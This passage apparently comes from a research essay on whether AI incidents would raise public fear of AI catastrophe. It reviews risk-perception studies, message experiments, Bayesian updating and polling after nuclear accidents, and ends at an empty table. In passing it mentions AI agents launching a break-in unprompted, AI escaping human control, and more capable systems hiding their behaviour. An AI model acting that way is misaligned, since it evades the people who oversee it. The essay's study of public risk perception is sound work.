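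Slovic's findings cannot show which effect is stronger, because they come from comparing hazards with one another, often using average ratings. Well-known hazards frighten people less, but making a hazard better known may not reduce fear of it, since many of the well-known ones may never have been very frightening. A proper test would follow the same people through several incidents and ask each time how well they think experts understand AI and how worried they are.

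### Personal relevance and psychological distance

A danger that people can connect to their own lives may be easier to take seriously. The usual evidence is the self-reference effect, which T. B. Rogers, Nicholas Kuiper and William Kirker first demonstrated in 1977. They showed people adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it rhymed with another word or whether it described them. In a surprise memory test afterwards, people were most likely to remember the adjectives they had been asked to compare with themselves.

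Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this to AI. They argue that a takeover is abstract because it matches nothing in human experience, while any parent can imagine losing a child. They point to the public reaction to Adam Raine's death. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to AI spread in late August 2025, then rose sharply.

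The original experiment tested memory for words, though, and remembering something is several steps away from believing in a danger. A parent may remember the Raine case for years without thinking that AI could escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, so there is no sign in the search data that concern about the case spread to extinction. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* also lists a strong tendency to underestimate one's own risk among the standard difficulties in the field. People could agree that an incident shows AI to be dangerous and still expect the harm to fall on someone else.

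Another explanation of personal relevance comes from construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, meaning things that are far away in time or space, happen to people unlike them, or seem unlikely. For example, a person invited to a wedding next year might think about love and celebration, but the day before it they will think about what to wear. Extinction caused by AI is distant in most of these ways for most people. An incident happening now to a real company might therefore make the whole subject feel closer and lead people to think about it in more detail.

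The theory was very influential, but its basic claim has not held up well. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of each everyday action, one about its purpose and the other about how to carry it out. The theory predicts that they will choose the purpose more often when the action is distant. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers supporting the theory.

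| Kind of distance | Effect in the original study | Effect in the large replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | New test, no single original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | New test, no single original | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined doing things next year instead of tomorrow chose, on average, about a third of one more abstract description out of 19. Social closeness had the opposite of the predicted effect because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions sounded more flattering, and people chose flattering descriptions for those close to them. The effect vanished when Calderon and colleagues corrected for this.

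Other checks have been similarly discouraging. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a SIPS conference abstract, reports that 19 out of 20 published studies failed to replicate in samples two and a half times the original size. This result is informative because the researchers chose the studies at random instead of picking famous or doubtful ones. However, they had not yet published a full paper.

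*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* disputes the large replication, arguing that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some instructions were confusing. It also criticises the translations. Its reanalysis and new study both found an effect of distance in time. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate, since Calderon and colleagues got nearly the same results after excluding the 17 per cent of participants who misunderstood the task. The other criticisms are harder to dismiss. An effect of time may well exist, but it looks much smaller than psychologists believed for twenty years.

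The result on likelihood is the most relevant to warning shots. An incident is supposed to make catastrophe seem more likely and so easier to picture, but in the replication, making actions seem more likely hardly changed how concretely people described them. The replication did not test whether a concrete story makes a distant danger seem closer. People can also care deeply about an abstract cause, and someone thinking about the practical details of an AI incident may be thinking about passwords rather than catastrophe.

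Research on climate change has raised the same doubt. Adrian Brügger and colleagues argued in 2015 that describing local, present-day effects might make people more willing to act, have no effect or backfire, depending on the person and on which psychological theory is right. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded in 2023 that most people already saw climate change as close, and that experiments had mostly failed to increase action by making it seem closer. The finding about closeness may not carry over to AI, since people have had much less time to come to see a takeover as close. The failed experiments are a more serious problem, because campaigners had tried for years to make climate change seem closer and had many more real events to point to.

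### Whether people shut out talk of extinction

A message about extinction could fail, however concrete it is, if people avoid thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues make this argument using terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and people respond by defending their existing beliefs and self-esteem. They conclude that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may attract attention and then lead most people to dismiss it. Existential risk also came last among the themes in their message test, but this result cannot show that fear of death was the reason.

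The theory's main experimental support has weakened. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else, and then everyone rates essays that praise or criticise their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the essay that praises their country. Many smaller studies had reported this effect, but *Many Labs 4*, a project led by Richard Klein, repeated this kind of experiment at many sites with a large sample and found no significant support for it. Supporters of the theory have disputed the analysis.

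The failure does not show that people are happy to discuss extinction. Rating essays about one's country is quite different from reading a warning about AI, and people may avoid the subject because it is unpleasant or they think they can do nothing about it. But the failure does remove much of the reason to treat avoidance as a fixed feature of human psychology, as Trippenbach and colleagues do when they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. It also weakens one argument for warning shots, which is that a harmless incident could get past people's defences where talk of death would not.

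### How concern spreads

All of these mechanisms concern one person at a time, but most people will hear about an incident from others who have already interpreted it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) describes how news of an event passes through scientists, journalists, campaign groups, officials and friends, each of whom can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales or new regulations, which can become news themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, people who relied on OpenAI's account would have learned something different from those who relied on Axios.

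The framework is useful for describing what happened after an event but makes few predictions. Analysts can say that society amplified the risk if concern rises, or played it down if it doesn't. To be useful here, the framework would have to predict which AI incidents will spread.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how concern about a danger can spread in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). An availability cascade begins when some people express concern about a danger. Hearing about it more often makes it seem more plausible to others, who then talk about it too and make it more familiar still. Some people join in because they assume that the others know something, while others have private doubts but do not want to look foolish or callous. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists who understand this process and try to start cascades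 by publicising a well-chosen event.

The part about reputation resembles Grace's suggestion that people hide their fears to avoid embarrassment. If worrying about AI became respectable, people who were already anxious might start to say so, and public concern could appear to rise quickly even though few people had changed their minds. An anonymous survey could help detect this. If people express much more concern to their friends than anonymously, social pressure probably explains part of the increase.

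A cascade also depends on repeated news coverage changing what people believe, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Pachur and colleagues found that media cases had little influence, and they cite other research in which films and news that repeated familiar information had small and short-lived effects at best. These findings are about individuals recalling examples, so coverage could still work through conversation and social pressure. But they make it less plausible that publicity alone will change many minds for long.

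### How much an incident should change someone's mind

Whether people would be right to worry more after an incident is a separate question. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a way to answer it. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the incident if the feared danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

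Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results. Suppose also that a certain kind of incident has a 30 per cent chance of happening if this view is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Imagine 1,000 such people, each in a different world, with the view true for 50 of them and false for 950. The incident will happen to 15 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so the view is true for 15 of the 110 people who see it. Someone who started at 5 per cent should therefore move to about 13.6 per cent after seeing the incident.

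The general formula, with p for the starting probability and L for the likelihood ratio, is:

new probability = (L × p) / (L × p + 1 − p)

Here L is 3, because the incident is three times as likely if the view is true. If another incident were only 1.1 times as likely, the same person should move from 5 per cent to about 5.5 per cent, a change too small for most surveys to detect. The calculation would be the same even if film of the second incident were far more frightening than film of the first.

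By the same formula, someone who goes from 5 to 30 per cent sure that the danger is real after an incident is assuming the incident was about eight times as likely with a real danger as without one. That may be reasonable, but they should be able to say what about the incident would be so surprising if the danger weren't real. If they can only say that they keep thinking about it, they are probably reacting to how vivid it was.

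Repetition can mislead people in the same way. Ten news reports about one break-in are roughly one piece of evidence, apart from any new facts they contain. If a reader treats each report as a separate incident with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their estimate rises from 5 to about 12 per cent. In an availability cascade, many people could make this mistake at once, each counting the others' alarm as further evidence.

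People should also become a little less worried when nothing happens, since incidents can only be informative if their absence is too. In the example with 1,000 people, 890 see no incident, and the view is true for 35 of them, or about 3.9 per cent. Carlsmith's warning that more capable systems may hide their behaviour is a reason to make the reduction smaller, because a quiet year would then be almost as likely if the danger were real as if it were not.

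The ratio is hard to choose. For the Hugging Face break-in, one person could reasonably go above 3 because nobody told the agents to attack. Another could stay close to 1 because they would expect careless testing to produce break-ins whether or not AI could ever cause a catastrophe. Surprise alone can't settle the disagreement, because a very surprising event should not change anyone's estimate if it is equally unlikely whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe.

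A vivid account can still improve people's estimates of the risk. Many people have never thought about whether AI could escape control, so if they tell a pollster the chance is 5 per cent, that figure may be little more than a guess. An incident may prompt them to consider reasons that were already available. Their estimate may then rise by more than the incident alone justifies, but end up closer to what the evidence as a whole supports.

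Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by giving people different versions of an incident. Some would read a plain account and others a dramatic one with the same facts. Within each group, half would read that a human had ordered the attack and half that the agents had started it on their own. People who are weighing the evidence should respond to who started the attack, because that changes how much the incident reveals about loss of control. The style of the account should affect them little.

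## Experiments on stories and messages about AI harm

Researchers have already run parts of such an experiment, mostly before the incidents of 2026. They gave people short stories, headlines or campaign messages about AI, or surveyed an audience before and after a talk. An older study did much the same with a television film about nuclear war. These studies give some idea of how much people's views can change, although not all of them included questions about catastrophe.

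### One victim or many

The identifiable-victim effect is people's tendency to respond more strongly to one particular person in need than to a larger number described by statistics. Much of the research on it concerns donations to charity. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) warned that identifiable and statistical victims differ in several ways at once, any of which could explain the effect. For example, a news story about a named child gives more detail than a number does, and the child has already been harmed, while a statistic may describe people who are only at risk.

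Tabi Ward led an honours project on whether the effect applies to fear of AI. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues describe short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers recruited 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Each person reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

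Concern rose after all of the stories, and it rose more after those about a single victim. But the difference between the two versions was only 0.06 points on the concern scale (p = 0.016), which is tiny on any common rating scale. The general rise is hard to interpret because everyone read a story about AI doing harm, and some may have reported more concern only because they guessed what the researchers expected. The comparison between versions mostly avoids this problem, since both groups could have made the same guess.

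Ward and colleagues explained the difference with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. About 0.04 of the 0.06 points came from how vivid people found the story, and almost none came from how controllable the risk seemed. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that stories about individuals worked because they were more vivid.

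One reader asked whether the researchers had used causal mediation analysis, a stricter method that specifies what must be true for an intermediate step to count as a cause. The reply pointed to the public data and code but did not address the method. The question matters because the researchers controlled which version people read, but not how vivid they found it. Someone with a strong imagination might find any story vivid and also worry more easily, so vividness could be correlated with concern without causing it. A better test would be to tell two groups about the same victim and give one group more detail.

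The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. This counts somewhat against the view that people need a real incident before they will worry. However, a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera, so the subject may have mattered more than whether the event had happened. Researchers could separate these effects by giving everyone the nerve-agent story and telling only half of them that it was true.

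The result may not carry over to extinction, which would have billions of victims and has not happened to anyone. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but still recommend making the danger vivid. One commenter doubted this advice and thought very specific stories about an AI takeover tend to backfire. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on how people argue about AI, describes one way this could happen. People seize on the scenario they find least plausible, explain why it is silly, and conclude there is nothing to fear. A real incident might partly prevent this, because nobody could call the early steps implausible once they had happened. But people could dismiss the later steps, from a break-in to a catastrophe, as easily as before.

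### Headlines about extinction

Critics of existential-risk campaigns often claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, and the researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

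One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

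The table shows how reading about catastrophe affected these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four apparent findings on average.

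| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
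| Capability to cause immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment, so the evidence favours Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the stronger claim that extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. The first experiment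 supports this, but the later ones do so only weakly.

The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. An effect of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point, which is considerable for five headlines. But for the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so their answers mixed forecasts with judgements about what is possible. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after the first experiment, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

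Participants in the third experiment also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate ones. This is odd, since extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some participants may not have pictured extinction, or the scale may have left them little room above the score they gave to losing jobs. The similar impact ratings also make it hard to tell which risks worried them most. The ratings mainly show that participants thought catastrophe less likely, not that they were "much more worried" about present risks, as Gilardi says in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. People can fear a less likely event more than a likelier one, such as a house fire more than a burst pipe.

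Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis by telling people about extinction and looking for a change in their views on smaller harms. Spillover from a warning shot would have to work in the other direction, with a smaller harm making people worry about extinction. A commenter on the *Worries about AI* essay pointed out that a result in one direction does not imply the same result in the other. For example, reading about extinction might leave people just as worried about biased hiring software, while reading about the software might convince them that AI is a matter for employment law. The experiments do suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI, so an incident could raise concern about extinction without first reducing concern about something else.

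Another version of the distraction argument concerns institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction have often helped each other in practice.

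### Which messages people say would move them

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believed after reading, while the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested messages to learn what would make people act. For this test, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

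The study used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which each question shows a few messages and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, so they saw any given message three or four times. When people are asked to rate every message, many give them all high scores, which MaxDiff prevents by making them choose. It is also easier than ranking all 18 messages.

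Suppose 100 people see the same four messages, and each person picks the most and least compelling. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling, minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +0.40 |
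| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 12 | 30 | −0.18 |
| Extinction | 8 | 55 | −0.47 |

The scores add up to zero because every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. If an incident made all 100 people twice as worried about all four dangers, but they still preferred the same messages, the scores would stay the same. A low score for extinction therefore shows only that people found the other messages more compelling. They may still think extinction is likely, and the message may still have worried them.

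In the real test, messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons scored modestly, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The results are therefore slightly less uniform than the paper's abstract, which describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

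Each theme's score also rests on only three messages, so one bad message can change it a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Three different messages about extinction might have done better, particularly if one had described a real incident. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message's theme matters more than its presentation, but they accept that they tested only a small part of what campaigners could say.

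The researchers ran the test nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so their respondents could not have had it in mind, but they did have cases involving children to draw on. Participants in Seismic's focus groups repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who had died by suicide. The test may therefore have compared a danger that had well-known victims with one that had none. But a Seismic poll in June 2025, before the Raine case became news, had already found that 52 per cent of parents were worried about their children befriending an AI, so the cases cannot explain all of the concern.

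People's stated reasons for acting may also be a poor guide to what they will do. Jobs came first in the test, even though people in the focus groups, who cared deeply about their jobs, rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since they want campaigns to concentrate on everyday harms and expect the resulting laws to help with catastrophic risks too. That strategy could succeed without convincing voters that extinction is possible.

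### An hour of argument

The Harvard survey described earlier, by contrast, asked directly about extinction, and its participants spent about an hour on the arguments. The March 2026 event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a conversation of about 35 minutes between Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, for example that models trained on human writing might be better at interpreting human values.

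The 20-point rise in the median estimate makes the effect look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median could jump 20 points if a few people near the middle moved up one range. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of attendees gave the same answer both times.

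*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. That result is 3,734 times as likely if people who changed went up at the observed rate as it is if both directions were equally likely, so the shift was almost certainly not due to chance. But we can't tell from the ratio whether the arguments caused it. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and there was no control group that attended a talk on another subject.

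About 180 people came to the event, but the researchers could match answers to both surveys for only 89 of them. Those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been less impressed. The contrast between newcomers and experts is also based on few people, since only 15 attendees said they knew a little about the subject and ten called themselves experts. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the report on the survey, acknowledge most of these problems, but a survey by someone with no part in the event would be more convincing.

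Still, people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, four months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that change was genuine and lasted, arguments can change interested newcomers' estimates without a new incident. A study that combined an incident with an explanation of what it meant would also need to test the explanation alone. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the explanation's effect for the incident's.

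### A film in place of an event

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Brandon Stoddard, the executive who had the idea, wanted to show what would happen to ordinary Americans rather than in the president's bunker. The film was set in the Midwest. Its viewers had never experienced a nuclear attack, but the fictional one had the detail and familiar setting that people expect of a warning shot.

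Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial effects on the salience of nuclear war, how likely people thought it was, and how they felt about it. People had less hope of surviving a nuclear war, less desire to survive one, and less confidence that they could help prevent one. Even so, more of them intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

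Many of the effects also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the controversy that had begun weeks before the broadcast. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons had organised viewing parties, supporters of nuclear deterrence had attacked the film, and a national teachers' organisation had told parents not to let their children watch alone. This fits the idea that people's concern depends partly on what others say about an event. An online experiment in which someone reads five headlines alone could therefore underestimate the effect of a widely discussed incident.

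It also makes the study harder to interpret. Non-viewers were not a proper control group, because the controversy had reached them too and the study had not assigned people to watch or not. The two surveys were also weeks apart, at a tense point in the Cold War, so other news could have affected the results.

Historians and campaigners disagree about how much the film achieved. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it a success that affected both public opinion and policy. Overpeck concludes that it had little effect on opinion about a nuclear freeze, though it drew many people into the debate. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Schofield and Pavelchak noted that polls at the time had measured views on government policy, and so missed changes in how people felt and what they intended to do. Support also had little room to grow, because in some 1982 polls as many as eight in ten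 Americans already favoured a freeze.

In the master's thesis *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) uses surveys from the 1980s to show that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had published an article in a magazine with about 80 million readers on "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. Despite the film and the article, nuclear war seemed no closer to the public than before. Powell argues that unemployment and the economy strongly influenced how people responded.

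Powell also draws on Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman's 1986 study of surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They separated nuclear concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from nuclear despair, the belief that such a war is likely and that humanity will probably not survive. The two were unrelated. Students with more concern were more interested in politics and more willing to take part in it, while those with more despair were less so. If the same is true of AI, an incident that makes extinction feel real could lead some people to write to their representatives and others to give up. Asking people only how likely they think extinction is would not distinguish these two groups.

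Trippenbach and colleagues think the film worked because its subject was more concrete than an AI takeover. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, the film is weak evidence that fiction can replace a real event, because it relied on events that had already happened. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in may also make future films about AI more believable, although that break-in killed nobody and was far less severe than the bombing of Hiroshima.

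### Testing a real incident

None of these five studies showed people a real case of loss of control and then asked how likely a catastrophe was. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, because one of their groups read rewritten headlines about present harms and then rated existential risks. Comparing that group's ratings with the control group's would directly test whether reading about present harms changes how people rate existential risks. Their article focuses on distraction, but their data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison.

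In their factor analysis, which looks for sets of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, questions about existential and immediate risks formed separate sets. This suggests that concern about one would not spread to the other simply because people lump everything about AI together. People can still see one danger as evidence of the other while treating them as distinct.

A test of spillover would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study needs roughly this many people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings:

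n = 15.7 × s² / d²

Suppose s is 1.1, which is plausible for a five-point scale. Detecting an effect of 0.25, about the size of the extinction headlines' effect on the capability rating, would take about 300 people per group. An incident that only hinted at extinction would probably have a smaller effect. If the effect were half as large, the study would need about 1,200 people per group, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had if they divided its participants equally. An effect of 0.05 would require about 7,600 per group.

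Even a clear negative result from their data would not settle whether warning shots make existential risk feel real, because their headlines about present harms dealt with problems such as bias and misinformation. Someone who reads that hiring software is unfair learns little about whether AI systems can escape control. The Hugging Face break-in is much closer to the catastrophe people fear, so it could raise estimates of extinction risk even if stories about everyday harms do not.

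## Nuclear accidents and public fear of nuclear power

Unlike those experiments, the history of nuclear power includes real accidents, with polls from before and after them. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and in March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. After each accident, researchers studied how it affected public opinion of nuclear power as a whole. But most of the polls measured support for nuclear power rather than how likely people thought a worse accident was. Support can fall without any rise in fear of catastrophe, for instance if people lose trust in the companies that run the plants.

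### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time and by most estimates did little damage, but American opinion changed quickly. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* (NickGabs, EA Forum, 2022) cites a 1994 review of polls by Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. Support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60 per cent before the accident to about 45 per cent immediately afterwards, while opposition rose from about 30 per cent to about 45. The essay also says that the share with no opinion fell from over 20 per cent to under 10. That cannot come from the same polls, since 60 and 30 leave only about 10 per cent undecided, so these figures are only approximate.

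Support recovered a little after a few months and then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident set off a second wave of news coverage. A poll taken during the recovery would have shown a smaller effect than one taken a few months earlier or later.

Support for nuclear power had also begun to decline before the accident. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) cites the same review as evidence that Three Mile Island reinforced a trend that began in the mid-1970s. Support had been consistently high in the 1960s, but by the 1980s most Americans opposed nuclear power. Negative coverage in the American media had overtaken positive coverage by the late 1960s, a decade before the accident.

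If support for nuclear power was already falling before an accident, comparing polls from before and after can overstate the accident's effect. Suppose support is falling by 4 points a year, and two polls taken two years apart, one on each side of an accident, show a fall of 15 points. The trend would account for 8 of those points, leaving 7 for the accident. After Three Mile Island, the immediate fall was probably too fast for the earlier trend to explain much of it. But that trend might have produced the anti-nuclear majority of the 1980s even without the accident.

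Other events can also fall between the two polls. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, opened less than two weeks before the accident, so the later polls would reflect the film too. Answers also depend on the question. Bauer and colleagues note that people are most favourable to nuclear energy in general, less so to building more plants, and least to a plant in their own area. Comparing a general question from before an accident with a local one from after it would show a fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

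NickGabs points out that several American accidents before Three Mile Island attracted far less attention, though some had killed people. This fits Slovic's idea that an accident's signal value matters more than its death toll, but luck and publicity also played a part. There was little other news that week, and television networks gave Three Mile Island 40 per cent of their evening coverage. A spokesman for the plant's operator said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", but the government's regulator soon said one was possible. Many local residents gave the conflicting information as their reason for leaving.

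People in different countries drew different lessons from the accident. According to a study by James Jasper, cited by Bauer and colleagues, it strengthened the case against nuclear power in the United States, while favourable opinion surged in France and Sweden.

### Chernobyl and the size of an accident

To compare the three accidents, Bauer and colleagues used polls that Bauer had collected over 25 years. They calculated an acceptance score for each country and year:

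acceptance = people in favour / (people in favour + people opposed)

The score excludes people with no opinion. On the American figures above, it would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 after Three Mile Island. Across the countries with data, the median fall was 0.109 after Three Mile Island (11 countries), 0.333 after Chernobyl (17) and 0.165 after Fukushima (32). Bauer and colleagues conclude that the public responds in proportion to the severity of the event. The falls do follow the order of severity, but three accidents are very few, and the countries differ from one accident to the next.

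Severity explains much less of the difference between countries' reactions to the same accident. Figures compiled by Ortwin Renn show that after Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose by more than 30 per cent in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12 to 18 per cent in several countries including Britain and France, and hardly at all in the United States. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry suggested that Americans may have thought an accident in a Soviet reactor had no bearing on their own. Reviews disagree about whether radiation explains the differences. Bauer and colleagues cite a review in which changes in European opinion varied with the amount of fallout, while the research NickGabs cites found no relation between a country's reaction and how badly the radiation affected it.

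Bas Verplanken surveyed people in the Netherlands three times and found that a catastrophic image of nuclear power, associated with nuclear bombs, became dominant after Chernobyl. This is one of the few findings about the kind of fear an accident creates. It is close to spillover, because a reactor accident strengthened the association between nuclear power and something far more destructive.

A small American study by Timothy McDaniels had more mixed results. After Chernobyl, people felt more dread of nuclear power but rated the risk as less severe, perhaps because they had imagined something worse than what happened. That would resemble Kates's finding that recent floods set an upper limit on the losses people worried about.

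Much of the loss of support was temporary. After Chernobyl, the worst accident in the nuclear industry's history, support in Europe recovered to its long-term trend, though not to its earlier level. Acceptance rose in many countries from the mid-1990s, about a decade after the accident, as the industry's supporters began to present nuclear power as an answer to climate change.

### Opinion around the world after Fukushima

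The best data are on the Fukushima accident. In *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) analysed answers from 23,331 people in 41 countries outside Japan, collected between 21 March and 10 April 2011. They excluded Morocco, where support for nuclear energy had apparently risen by 20 points, as an outlier. Overall, support had fallen from 51 to 46.5 per cent. It fell by 19 points in Iraq and by 1 point in Colombia, and was unchanged in Spain.

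The figure of 51 per cent comes from people's memories. Most of the countries had no recent, comparable poll, so the pollsters asked people what they had thought before the accident, shortly after asking whether they had heard of it. People who recall an old opinion usually understate how much they have changed. Latré and colleagues expected people to overstate the change here, because the news and the questionnaire had drawn their attention to the accident.

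Bauer and colleagues avoided relying on memory by comparing polls taken at the time. They say people overestimate how far their views have changed when asked afterwards. Yet the falls in acceptance they found, a median of 0.165 and an average of 0.09 in a statistical model of 23 countries, are larger than the 4.5 points in the recalled data. The questions and countries differ, so the gap does not prove that memory hid part of the change, but it makes the direction of the error in recalled data hard to know. The fall itself is not in doubt, and an existing trend can explain very little of it, because average acceptance had moved by about 0.005 or less a year between 2008 and 2010.

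The change was larger in Japan. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation after the 2011 Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident* reports that when Nakayachi and colleagues asked people there how anxious they were about 51 hazards, a nuclear accident ranked 19th in 2008 and second in 2012. Earlier, distant accidents had less effect. *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* describes a study by Kanda and colleagues, which found that Japanese people's view of nuclear risk stayed much the same from 1983 to 2007, a period that included Chernobyl, except among researchers, whose judgements moved with world events.

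### A Chinese city with its own nuclear plant

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) reports two surveys of residents of Lianyungang, a city near the Tianwan nuclear plant and about 1,960 kilometres from Fukushima. The first covered 300 residents in August 2008, and the second covered a separate sample of 368 between 30 March and 7 April 2011. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 5.

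| Measure | 2008 | 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
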